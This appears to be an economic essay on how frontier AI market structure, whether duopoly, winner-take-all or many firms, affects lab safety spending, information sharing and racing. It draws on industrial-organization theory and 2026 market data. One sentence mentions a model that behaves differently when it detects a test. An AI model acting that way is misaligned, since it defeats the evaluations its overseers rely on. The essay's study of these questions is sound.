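# Does a stable duopoly or a winner-take-all market make AI safer?

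## The question and the terms it needs

In economics, market structure means how many firms sell a product, how strong they are relative to each other, and how easily customers can move between them. Industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies it, has mostly looked at its effect on prices, quality and invention. With AI, it also matters whether market structure makes a serious accident or misuse more likely. The firms concerned are frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are few of them, and Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, already describes the field as down to two.

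Two plausible arguments lead to opposite answers. One is that rivals force each other to cut corners. Chips, engineers and time used to test one model are not available to build the next. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed when more firms are in the race. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the same pressure in everyday competition, where a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one.

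When every firm reasons this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each lowers safety to keep up with its rivals and all end up worse off than if none had. People at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have described their industry in similar terms by signing a petition that says no lab can slow down alone without falling too far behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did. If this race is the only way competition affects safety, a market with fewer firms is safer, and a market with one firm is safest.

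The opposing argument is that rivals discipline each other. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a competitor has reason to look for faults in the other firm's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and build safer products, so far as customers want them and can tell the difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that after a few such messages those companies take an interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. He has an obvious stake in this account, and he also concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is real.

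A single firm faces none of this pressure. It could still have internal checks, but Forethought argues that these would depend on the firm's policy rather than its need to survive competition, so the firm could drop them more easily. *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, an essay about the dangers of one dominant AI project, holds that having several projects would ease much of the worry, which implies that having only one is the most dangerous case.

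Both arguments could be right, in different markets. "Competition" covers situations that have little in common.

### The number of firms and the size of the prize

A duopoly is a market with two sellers. It is stable when the two are similarly strong and both expect to stay in business regardless of which is ahead. In a winner-take-all market, one firm ends up with nearly all the profit. Asking which is safer means comparing markets that differ in both the number of firms and the reward for coming first.

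That reward is the winner's prize, the extra amount a firm earns by coming first instead of second. Two markets of the same size can have very different prizes. Suppose two labs make $110 billion a year between them. If the leader makes $60 billion and the runner-up $50 billion, the prize is $10 billion. If the leader makes $100 billion and the runner-up $10 billion, the prize is $90 billion. A lab that slips to second place because it spent an extra month on testing could absorb the loss in the first market, but would lose most of its business in the second.

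The investor David Sacks has described frontier AI as a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, writes that the two companies' split has led to something like a race toward ever more powerful models. Both descriptions can be true, because two firms can hold most of a market and still fight over which of them will keep it. Even in a stable duopoly, where both firms are sure to survive, tens of billions may depend on who arrives first.

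The number of firms matters separately from the size of the prize. With more labs, each has more rivals who might overtake it, and each is a smaller part of the industry, with less reason to care about damage to the rest. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, formally models the contest for commercial leadership separately from the danger common to all the labs. Distinguishing the number of labs from the size of the prize is also useful in practice, because a merger changes the number of labs, while a rule that lets customers take their data and settings to a rival shrinks the prize without changing the number.

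Economists already distinguish competition in the market, where several sellers keep serving customers and try to win more from each other, from competition for the market, where sellers compete to become the only one. BIAC's *Competition for-the-market* (2019), a submission from the group representing business at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, traces contests to become the only seller to the characteristics of certain products. Governments also create these contests deliberately when they grant a concession, such as the sole right to run a city's buses for ten years. The OECD's *Competition For-the-market* explains that practice.

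Private firms fight the same kind of contest with introductory offers and price wars, accepting thin profits now for power over customers later. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, note that this can be fiercer than ordinary competition. So a winner-take-all market has two phases. A lab has strong reason to hurry while it is fighting for the market, but may have very little once it has won. The market moves from the first phase to the second through tipping, the process by which a small lead grows until one firm has nearly the whole market.

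Putting the number and the prize together gives five cases.

| Case | What is at stake in coming first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A settled single winner | Little, since the contest is over | A water company that owns the only pipes in a city |
| A contest to become the single winner | Nearly the whole market | Ride-hailing firms that sell rides below cost in a new city, each hoping the others will give up |
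| Two level firms, small prize | A brief gain in sales | Coca-Cola and Pepsi, when one launches a new flavor a month before the other |
| Two level firms, large prize | A large, lasting gain | Two drug companies racing to patent the same treatment, both with other medicines to sell |
| Many firms | Usually little | Bakeries in a big city |

The ride-hailing firms and the drug companies differ in what happens to the loser. A ride-hailing firm that loses leaves the city, while a drug company that loses stays and competes with the same rival for the next patent. The term "many firms" also leaves out how much a firm gains by being first. Bakeries gain almost nothing, but twenty labs each hoping to reach AGI first would be competing in a crowded market for an enormous prize.

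Even a settled winner has won only within a particular country or bloc. A single western AGI project would have no western competitor, as Forethought points out, but it might still race with China.

### What makes the prize large or small

A network effect is a gain to each user from other people using the same product. A messaging app, for example, is of little use to someone whose friends all use a different one. A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or data by moving to another supplier. Someone who changes banks may have to redirect their salary, rent and subscriptions. Similarly, a business that has built its software around one lab's model has to test everything again when it moves to another lab's.

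Switching costs and network effects can both lock customers in, which makes an early lead more valuable. Farrell and Klemperer explain that switching costs give a seller power over the buyers it already has, while network effects extend that power to other buyers.

Multi-homing, which means using two or more competing suppliers at the same time, works against this. For example, some people keep two ride-hailing apps on their phone and compare prices. A customer who already uses two suppliers can shift work from one to the other in an afternoon, so a firm that falls behind for a month has not lost that customer for good.

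First-mover advantage is the extra market share or profit that a firm gets by arriving first and keeps after rivals arrive. A café that takes the only kiosk in a railway station on a twenty-year lease has this advantage. If an AI lab loses its lead when a rival catches up three months later, it had no first-mover advantage in this sense, even if it profited in the meantime.

Open-weight models also limit the prize. Anyone can download and run these models using their published parameters, the numbers set during training. A leader will struggle to charge much for something customers can run themselves. But people with bad intentions can run these models too, so a smaller prize of this sort does not automatically mean less danger.

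### What counts as safer

Market structure may affect safety in at least three ways, and they need separate verdicts.

Safety spending is the money, staff, time and computing power that a lab devotes to finding and fixing dangers. As Gan describes it, the same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, and an hour of computing used for one is unavailable for the others.

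Labs can also share safety information. A lab may discover that a safeguard fails, or that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and rivals with similar models would benefit from knowing. The lab might publish the finding to look responsible, or stay quiet because it is embarrassing or commercially useful. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes joint safety research as one way out of a race to the bottom. An expert who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) went further, suggesting that developers jointly own an insurance company, police each other through it and set minimum standards.

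The last outcome is resistance to racing, which is labs' ability to slow down when that is prudent, even though a rival might not. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stresses that it does not mean halting training. A lab that paces alone takes the commercial risk alone. This makes a common rule attractive, meaning a speed limit or safety requirement that binds every firm in the market. People disagree about who should write such a rule. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the labs do it because the leading firm's proposals tend to serve its own interests.

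These outcomes don't always occur together. A lab can double its safety budget and keep racing. In September 2026, five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the chip maker Nvidia committed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Gan observes that the accord doesn't limit speed. A settled single winner might neither race nor spend much on safety, because it would have no rival to race and nobody pressing it to spend.

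### Who bears the harm

An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than the firm that causes it and the firm's customers. For example, a restaurant might pour grease down the drain until the sewer blocks and floods its neighbors' basements. The neighbors may never learn whose grease it was, and if they never ate there, they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. If the restaurant serves bad fish instead, the harm falls on its diners, who notice and eat somewhere else next time.

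AI products can do both kinds of damage. A coding assistant that deletes a company's files harms a paying customer, who will probably notice. A model that helps somebody make sexual images of a person without her consent (an example from Bengio and colleagues) harms someone who may never have used the product.

Competition affects these harms differently. A second restaurant gives the diner somewhere else to go, and a second lab does the same for the company with the deleted files, provided that the company can tell which lab is more careful and can afford to switch. When customers cannot switch, competition puts less pressure on the lab. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes concentrated power as worst where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate terms, change providers or obtain a review. A rival restaurant does not help the people whose basements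 flooded, and may even make things worse, because a restaurant that skips the grease trap can charge less than one that installs it.

Many of a lab's customers are companies that build products on its models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this supply chain and finds that the lab at the top may invest too little in safety, because nobody pays it for the full benefit of its safety work.

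Discussing the largest dangers requires one more term, hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. An old gas boiler has a hazard this winter even if it has run safely for twenty years. Small hazards add up. In Gan's illustration, one percent a month comes to a chance of about 11 percent over a year. A lab that slows down knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at each level, exposed to whatever hazard remains.

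A catastrophe that began at one lab could ruin the other labs and everyone else. The labs are like owners in an apartment building where every apartment has an old boiler. An owner who skips the yearly service saves the whole fee but bears only part of the added risk, because an explosion would wreck the neighbors' homes too. If one person bought every apartment, she would have to count all the damage to the building, but short of a lawsuit, she would have no financial reason to count damage to the houses across the street. Similarly, a merged lab would take account of losses that used to fall on its rivals, but not of losses to the public. Gan makes the same distinction between the pace that would be best for all the labs jointly and the pace that would be best for society.

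## What makes a market tip to one firm, and how far frontier AI has tipped

Whether one lab, two or several end up at the frontier depends on forces economists know from other industries. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many firms entered and lost money for years until one or a few survivors began earning monopoly profits. They attribute that outcome to economies of scale, network effects, feedback from user data and customers' inertia. Another force is specific to AI, where a lab can use its best model to help build the next one. Some of these forces favor a few firms rather than a single winner.

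### Network effects

In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling described competition using two shops on a street, with customers spread evenly along it. The street can also represent differences in taste. With one lab at each end, a customer's position shows how well each lab's model suits her work. A customer at one end would lose *t* dollars a month by using the product from the other end. Someone a quarter of the way along loses a quarter of *t* with the nearer product and three quarters of *t* with the farther one.

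Later versions of the model add a network effect, *a*, the benefit each customer would get if everyone used the same product. If 60 percent of customers use a product, each of them gets 60 percent of *a*.

Suppose *t* is $10, both labs charge the same price, and each has half the market. Then a few customers switch by chance, which gives the left-hand lab 55 percent. For the next customer along the street, the left-hand product is a worse fit by 10 percent of *t*, or $1 a month. But the left-hand lab also leads by 10 percentage points in users, which is worth 10 percent of *a* to her. If *a* is $6, that lead is worth only 60 cents, so she stays with the right-hand lab, the customers who switched come back, and the market returns to an even split. If *a* is $12, the lead is worth $1.20, so she switches too. That makes the left-hand lab more attractive still, and others follow until the right-hand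 lab has no customers. Both labs survive only if *t* is greater than *a*.

The same comparison determines prices. If lab 1 charges *p*₁ and lab 2 charges *p*₂, lab 1's share of the market is

1/2 + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / (2(*t* − *a*))

The closer *a* is to *t*, the more customers a price cut wins. Each lab keeps cutting its price until a further cut would lose more on existing customers than it would gain from new ones. At that point, the price is *t* − *a* above the cost of serving a customer. The results below set *t* at $10.

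| Network benefit *a* | Extra market share from a $1 price cut | Monthly profit margin per customer |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 points | $10 for both labs |
| $6 | 12.5 points | $4 for both labs |
| $9 | 50 points | $1 for both labs |
| $12 | The market has tipped | $2 for the winner, on every customer |
| $20 | The market has tipped | $10 for the winner, on every customer |

In the last two rows, the winner can charge up to *a* − *t* above cost before the customers it suits least would prefer a rival that has no customers and sells at cost.

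The labs compete hardest just before the market tips. When *a* is $9, a lab that cut its price by $1 would take the rival's entire half of the market, so neither lab can keep a margin above $1.

For AI models, *a* is small. Korinek and Vipra point out that a ChatGPT user gets little direct benefit when other people join. That could change if models become platforms, products that other companies build on. Outsiders made more than 100,000 customized versions of ChatGPT within a year of OpenAI letting them do so. If customers choose a lab for its add-ons, and developers write add-ons for the lab with the most customers, *a* rises, as it did for computer operating systems.

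The product difference *t* is also modest but not zero. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also scores some fields separately. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The pattern continued with the next models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did poorly at software engineering.

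Thin profit margins are therefore hard to interpret. The margin *t* − *a* is small when network effects are nearly as large as product differences, which means the market is about to tip. It is also small when both are close to zero, in which case nothing pulls the market toward one firm. Korinek and Vipra's description of September 2024 fits the second case. OpenAI's best model had about a 52 percent chance of beating Google's when users compared their answers, and many observers thought prices barely covered running costs.

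### Fixed costs

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Frontier AI resembles one in some ways. A lab pays to train a model once and can then serve any number of customers for only the cost of running it, so two labs that train similar models together pay twice for nearly the same thing. One model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays, which spreads the cost of training over many industries.

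High fixed costs do not keep a market concentrated if the market grows and the costs don't. Suppose a competitive model costs $1 billion to train, and labs keep 30 cents of every dollar of sales after running costs. A $10 billion market leaves $3 billion to pay for training, enough for three labs. A $100 billion market could support thirty, or somewhat fewer once competition lowers their margins.

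In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why many markets never fragment like this. If customers choose the better product and spending can improve quality, firms in a larger market have reason to spend more on it. If sales grow tenfold, a lab can afford to spend $10 billion on a model that takes customers from labs spending $1 billion. The others have to match it or leave, and there is still room for only three. Sutton compared food and drink industries in six countries. In industries such as salt, where advertising does little, bigger countries tended to have less concentrated markets. Where firms competed through heavy advertising, a few kept large shares whatever the country's size.

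Korinek and Vipra describe the same escalation in AI. They cite estimates that spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled each year, and they warn that a market of any given size can support fewer and fewer labs. They could not tell whether costs or sales would grow faster. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and Anthropic investor, has since estimated in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that companies' yearly spending on using generative AI rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $176.8 billion in September 2026. By that estimate, these sales grew about a hundredfold, while a cost that tripled every year would have grown less than thirtyfold.

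Sales have grown faster than that trend, but the labs have spent much of the difference. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on Menlo's findings, developing models now costs $102.5 billion a year, or 58 cents for every dollar companies spend on using AI. The share of that spending going to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50% to 69% in a year. As Sutton's theory would predict, the market has grown a hundredfold without making room for many more leading labs.

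How many firms can survive also depends on how much customers differ. Avner Shaked and Sutton studied markets where everybody prefers the better product but some will pay more for it than others. Suppose two models cost the same to run, and customers would pay between $10 and $15 extra for the better one. The leader can charge just under $10 above cost and sell to everyone, even if the runner-up sells at cost.

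If the most demanding customer would pay $40 extra instead, with the others spread evenly between $10 and $40, the leader does better to charge $23.33 above cost and keep 78 percent of customers. The runner-up sells to the other 22 percent at $6.67 above cost. In this simple version, the runner-up survives only if the most demanding customers value the improvement more than twice as much as the least demanding. Shaked and Sutton used the term "natural oligopoly" for a market with room for only a few firms. The limit on the number of firms holds when improving quality mainly raises development costs and leaves running costs about the same.

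AI customers differ in spending by far more than a factor of two. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) analyzes payments by American businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card and bill-payment company. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1 percent of firms is $10,200. Better models also tend to cost more to run. OpenAI charges four times as much for GPT-6.2 Astra as for its everyday model, GPT-6.2 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). If that price gap roughly follows running costs, cheaper models will keep customers who don't need the best model, and AI has room for more sellers than a pure natural oligopoly does.

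Newcomers can still reach the top if they are very rich. Korinek and Vipra note that Elon Musk's xAI got a model into the top three within 17 months of its founding. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, which *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) calls Meta's first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Smaller firms have fared worse. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google absorbed much of Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, and Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played a large part in those deals. Fixed costs limit the frontier to a handful of firms, but these figures don't show that costs limit it to one.

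### Feedback from users and from AI-assisted research

A lab with more users collects more conversations, which it can use to improve its model and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra consider this loop real but secondary, because most improvement comes from other sources. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data can favor the lab that is behind if the benefit of extra data falls off quickly enough. For example, if a model's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of conversations, a lab that goes from one million conversations to two million cuts its errors by 29 percent, while a lab that adds another million to its 100 million cuts them by only half a percent.

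AI-assisted research could more plausibly produce a single winner. Korinek and Vipra argue that a lab with better internal models will build the next version faster, which may let the leader keep widening its lead unless progress becomes harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model that could improve itself without human help would leave competitors unable to catch up.

The gap in ability between two labs can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If models of equal ability speed up every lab's research equally, a lab that is three months behind stays three months behind, because it passes every milestone three months after the leader. If ability on some measure doubles every year, a three-month lead puts the leader 19 percent ahead. If it doubles every three months, the same lead gives the leader twice its rival's ability. For the lag itself to grow, the leader needs something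 its rival lacks, such as more chips. The lag shrinks when the rival can copy the leader, but Korinek and Vipra note that copying has become harder since labs stopped publishing their methods freely.

Progress did accelerate in 2026, at least at OpenAI. The company's own measure of its models' error in predicting the next piece of text barely moved from late 2023 through 2025, then fell about fifteen times as fast in 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*). OpenAI has been spending much more on AI coding agents for its own staff (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which may explain some of the acceleration, but more computing power could too. People still do a large part of the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own research and communications, and none met Epoch's standard for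 employees.

No lab has yet taken a clear lead with a publicly available model. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 166, was closer to the lead than any Google model since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On November 11, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had since set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released by November 17, scored about the same.

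This is good evidence against a runaway leader among the models customers can buy, but weaker evidence about the labs' internal models, which would drive the feedback. OpenAI already has an unreleased model that does better than GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's prediction measure. If a lab kept its best model for its own researchers, its lead could grow for months before any public ranking changed.

### Switching costs and using several suppliers

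Suppose moving to another lab would cost a business $30,000 in testing and rewriting software. Its current lab can then charge up to $30,000 more than a rival would without losing its business. Labs know this in advance, so they will offer up to $30,000 in discounts to win the customer. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern a bargain followed by a rip-off.

Lock-in of this kind tends to keep market shares stable and can even help smaller firms. A lab with many locked-in customers loses money by cutting its price, because most of the discount goes to people who would have stayed anyway. A small lab has few such customers, so it can undercut the larger one to win new ones. Switching costs can lead to monopoly when network effects are also strong, or when one lab happens to have most of the customers when switching becomes hard.

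Multi-homing, or using more than one competing platform, weakens lock-in. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole studied it in payment cards, where a shop can refuse the card with higher fees and still make the sale if most shoppers carry two. If each shopper carries only one, the shop has to accept every card, and each card company can charge the shop for access to customers it can't otherwise reach. Mark Armstrong called this a competitive bottleneck. An AI assistant could become one if employees used it for everything, because software companies would then have to connect to it on whatever terms the lab set. If employees moved between two assistants, neither lab could demand as much.

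Many businesses pay more than one lab. In Kharazian's data for October 2026, 44.8 percent of firms paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Only 56.8 percent paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent paid both, or about half of the firms that paid for AI. In an older panel of about 1,000 midsize and large companies, which the venture capital firm a16z cites, about 85 percent used OpenAI and 55 percent used Anthropic, so at least 40 percent used both.

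A business can use AI from two labs more easily than it can build software that works well with both. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey of 169 organizations about the platforms that coordinate their AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Seventy-five of them used OpenAI's platform, 65 Google's, 45 Anthropic's and 31 Microsoft's, so there was a lot of overlap. But 69 percent of OpenAI's users made its platform their main one, compared with 38 percent of Anthropic's. The ranking means little, because the respondents chose to take part and the leading platform changed with the sample from month to month. The difference between using a platform and depending on it is more important, because a business whose software works properly with only one lab gains little from an account with another.

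AI agents can weaken or strengthen lock-in. Korinek and Vipra expected users' inertia to protect whichever lab was ahead. Agents don't have this inertia, and Menlo Ventures found that they generate 80 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models and lets them send the next request to a different lab by changing a setting. In the week of September 7, spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. But an agent that has built up months of memory about a company's files, permissions and preferences is hard to replace, unless the company can transfer that memory to another agent.

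Some firms now sell the choice of model as part of their product. Patience describes a Google agent that picks between Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job, and a small Microsoft model that routes requests to other models. He argues that whoever chooses the model owns the customer relationship. If so, customers who use a router could avoid being locked in to one model but become locked in to the router. Businesses seem to anticipate this. In Marshall's survey, 33 percent expected to control their agents through a mix of a lab's tools and outside ones, and 26 percent expected to leave control to a lab or another model provider. Their most common worry about provider control was losing flexibility across models and tools.

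Safety may affect these decisions as well. In an earlier Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), the most common reason companies gave for moving to a new model was security and safety (46 percent), followed by price (44 percent) and performance (42 percent). Business buyers often use "security" to mean keeping their own data private, so this is weak evidence that they care about dangers to the public.

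All these figures come from a market growing so fast that lock-in has hardly mattered yet. By Menlo's estimates, more than 80 percent of what companies now spend on using AI was added in the past year. In such a market, a lab can lose half its share without losing a customer. But growth has slowed sharply in some data. Kharazian finds that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65 percent in October. If that continues, labs will have to win customers from each other, and switching costs will matter much more.

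### The market in late 2026

OpenAI's early lead did not tip this market. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, brought in 69 percent of generative AI revenue, according to Korinek and Vipra. Menlo estimates that OpenAI has since fallen behind in the enterprise market.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 50% | 12% |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% |
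| Late 2025 | 27% | 40% |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. For instance, Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) describes its mid-2025 figures as shares of usage, while the last two rows measure spending through APIs, the connections that let other companies' software use a model. Still, a fall from half the market to a quarter in about eighteen months is too large to be explained by differences in definition.

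Since then the market has become more concentrated, around a different leader. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and an even duopoly 5,000. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Using Menlo's shares for the three labs, the score rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100. Google's share of API spending fell from 21 to 9 percent in the past year, leaving the market close to a duopoly with one stronger firm.

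Other measures show a more even market. Pejic puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, and notes that ChatGPT still dominates among consumers, though its lead is shrinking. He also thinks API figures understate Google's position, because Google sells much of its AI within its office software and cloud services. The enterprise numbers depend on so few buyers that the ranking could change if a few of them switched. In Kharazian's data, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Patience reports that two customers provided about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

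Prices have fallen quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which costs about 40 percent less to run than July's Opus 5, and OpenAI cut the prices of its everyday models. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, quotes Kharazian calling these cuts a price war that reduces both labs' ability to profit. In November, OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 percent below its predecessor. The average price that Ramp's customers paid for a million tokens, the small units of text that labs charge for, fell 21 percent in one month.

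Prices would not fall like this in a market settling under one winner. But part of the fall comes from efficiency, as both labs say, and part may come from customers choosing smaller models, so we can't infer profit margins directly from it. In the Hotelling example, a price war can happen either because the products are similar and the market has no tendency to tip, or because firms are fighting just before it tips. Since network effects are weak, similar products are the more likely explanation.

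Open-weight models add to the pressure. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures their lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in the intervening 29 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average lag of about four months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

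Suppose an open-weight model can do a job for $1, and a frontier model saves the customer $3 worth of corrections on the same job. The frontier lab can charge at most $4. Patience applies this to the whole market, saying that open models don't need to win market share to set the price. In Menlo's survey, open models handle 19 percent of American companies' usage but receive only 4 percent of spending. The price difference explains almost all of the gap between usage and spending, since 岳 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones.

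*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discusses the fear that models will become commodities that earn their makers almost no profit. That has not happened yet. In October, the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5 percent of spending by Ramp's customers, slightly more than in September. The firm with the best model can charge a lot for it, but only until someone else offers one as good. Open-weight models take a few months to catch up.

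### One winner, two or several

Commentators who see a two-firm race disagree about which firms are in it. Parekh names Anthropic and OpenAI. Their best models are equally good, each company is worth more than $1 trillion, and they have committed to spend about $895 billion and $750 billion on computing, respectively. Pejic names Anthropic and Google. He argues that OpenAI's operating loss last quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market, while a disappointing valuation could hurt OpenAI if it tried to do the same. Google can fund its models from its other businesses and makes its own chips. Kharazian expects a three-way race that includes SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, whose share of Ramp's customers rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3 percent.

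Parekh mostly compares the labs' current positions, while Pejic asks who can keep paying. If Sutton's theory applies, Pejic's question matters more for the long run, since the firms that survive are those that can match each increase in spending. His answer is less certain, because OpenAI is preparing to go public and one good year could change investors' minds. That uncertainty itself matters, because it is hard to call the market a stable duopoly as long as OpenAI has reason to worry about falling behind.

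Fixed costs are currently the strongest force, and they favor a frontier of perhaps two to five firms, all with access to enormous amounts of money. Customers use several suppliers, which makes it easier for a lab in second or third place to survive. Open-weight models keep the market below the frontier crowded. Network effects, which tipped many earlier technology markets, are too weak here to produce a single winner unless the labs' agent platforms change that.

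AI-assisted research is the exception, because it could turn a lead of a few months into control of the market even if customers can switch freely and every rival can raise money. Nobody has seen this happen, and the near tie at the top of Epoch's index is evidence against it for now. But even if a lab's managers think it unlikely, believing that whoever leads at some point in the next few years may stay ahead for good will make them value winning far more than they would based on this year's sales alone.

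## How the number of labs and the winner's prize change a development race

Economists began modeling races for a single prize in the 1970s, mostly with patents in mind. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) analyzed firms that pay for research up front and then wait for a breakthrough. A firm that spends more is more likely to succeed in any given month, and only the first to succeed gets the patent. When another firm enters, each firm spends a little less because its chance of winning has fallen, but total spending rises and the breakthrough comes sooner.

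Suppose a patent is worth $100 billion, and a firm has to spend four times as much to double its speed. Ignoring interest, two firms would spend $12.5 billion each, and three would spend $11.1 billion each. Adding the third firm shortens the expected wait for the invention by 29 percent, and so does keeping two firms and doubling the patent's value to $200 billion.

Whether each firm works less hard when rivals join depends on whether it commits its research spending up front or pays as it goes. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde showed that if firms pay month by month and stop paying when somebody wins, each one works harder as the number of rivals grows. A frontier lab does some of both, since it commits to data centers years ahead but pays its researchers monthly.

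### Level rivals and settled winners

Loury's race has only one step, so nobody can be ahead in it. In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races with several steps. They found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap between them narrows.

For example, suppose two equally fast labs each need one more breakthrough to win. The whole prize depends on who makes the next breakthrough. If instead one lab needs one breakthrough and the other needs three, the lab behind has a one in eight chance of winning. That chance rises to one in four if it makes the next breakthrough and falls to zero if the leader does. Only a quarter of the prize depends on the next breakthrough, so both labs have less reason to hurry.

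In 1983, Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed that even a tiny lead can end a race if the firm behind can see the lead and has no way to overtake. If overtaking is possible, the race continues. Frontier AI in late 2026 fits this second case, since OpenAI and Anthropic have traded first place on Epoch's index within weeks. By this theory, two evenly matched labs would race hard even if both were sure to survive.

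A lab that has already won the market has a reason to take its time. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the new product replaces one the monopolist already sells. Economists call this the replacement effect. If a lab earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $15 billion from a better one, the better model adds $5 billion a year. A newcomer with the same model could gain up to $15 billion.

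A monopolist with little reason to race may gain one when a credible challenger appears, as Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982. Suppose a newcomer with the better model would earn $8 billion and leave the old lab with $4 billion, because the two would compete on price. The old lab would then earn $11 billion more by arriving first than by losing the race, while the newcomer would gain $8 billion. A dominant lab that feels threatened can therefore race harder than its challenger.

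Philippe Aghion and colleagues combined some of these ideas in a 2005 study of British firms from 1973 to 1994. Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell, in an inverted U. They explained the rise by firms that were level with their rivals, which had more to gain from pulling ahead when competition squeezed the profits of staying level. They explained the fall by firms that were already behind, which stopped trying to catch up because it would earn them only a thin margin.

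This makes it harder to see the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic as good news for safety. Thin profits while the labs are level can make the winner's prize larger. The price war makes winning less attractive only if the leader's profits are thin too, for instance because open-weight models are close behind.

### Races that can end in disaster

Models of patent races don't include accidents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race in which labs can move faster by being less careful about safety.

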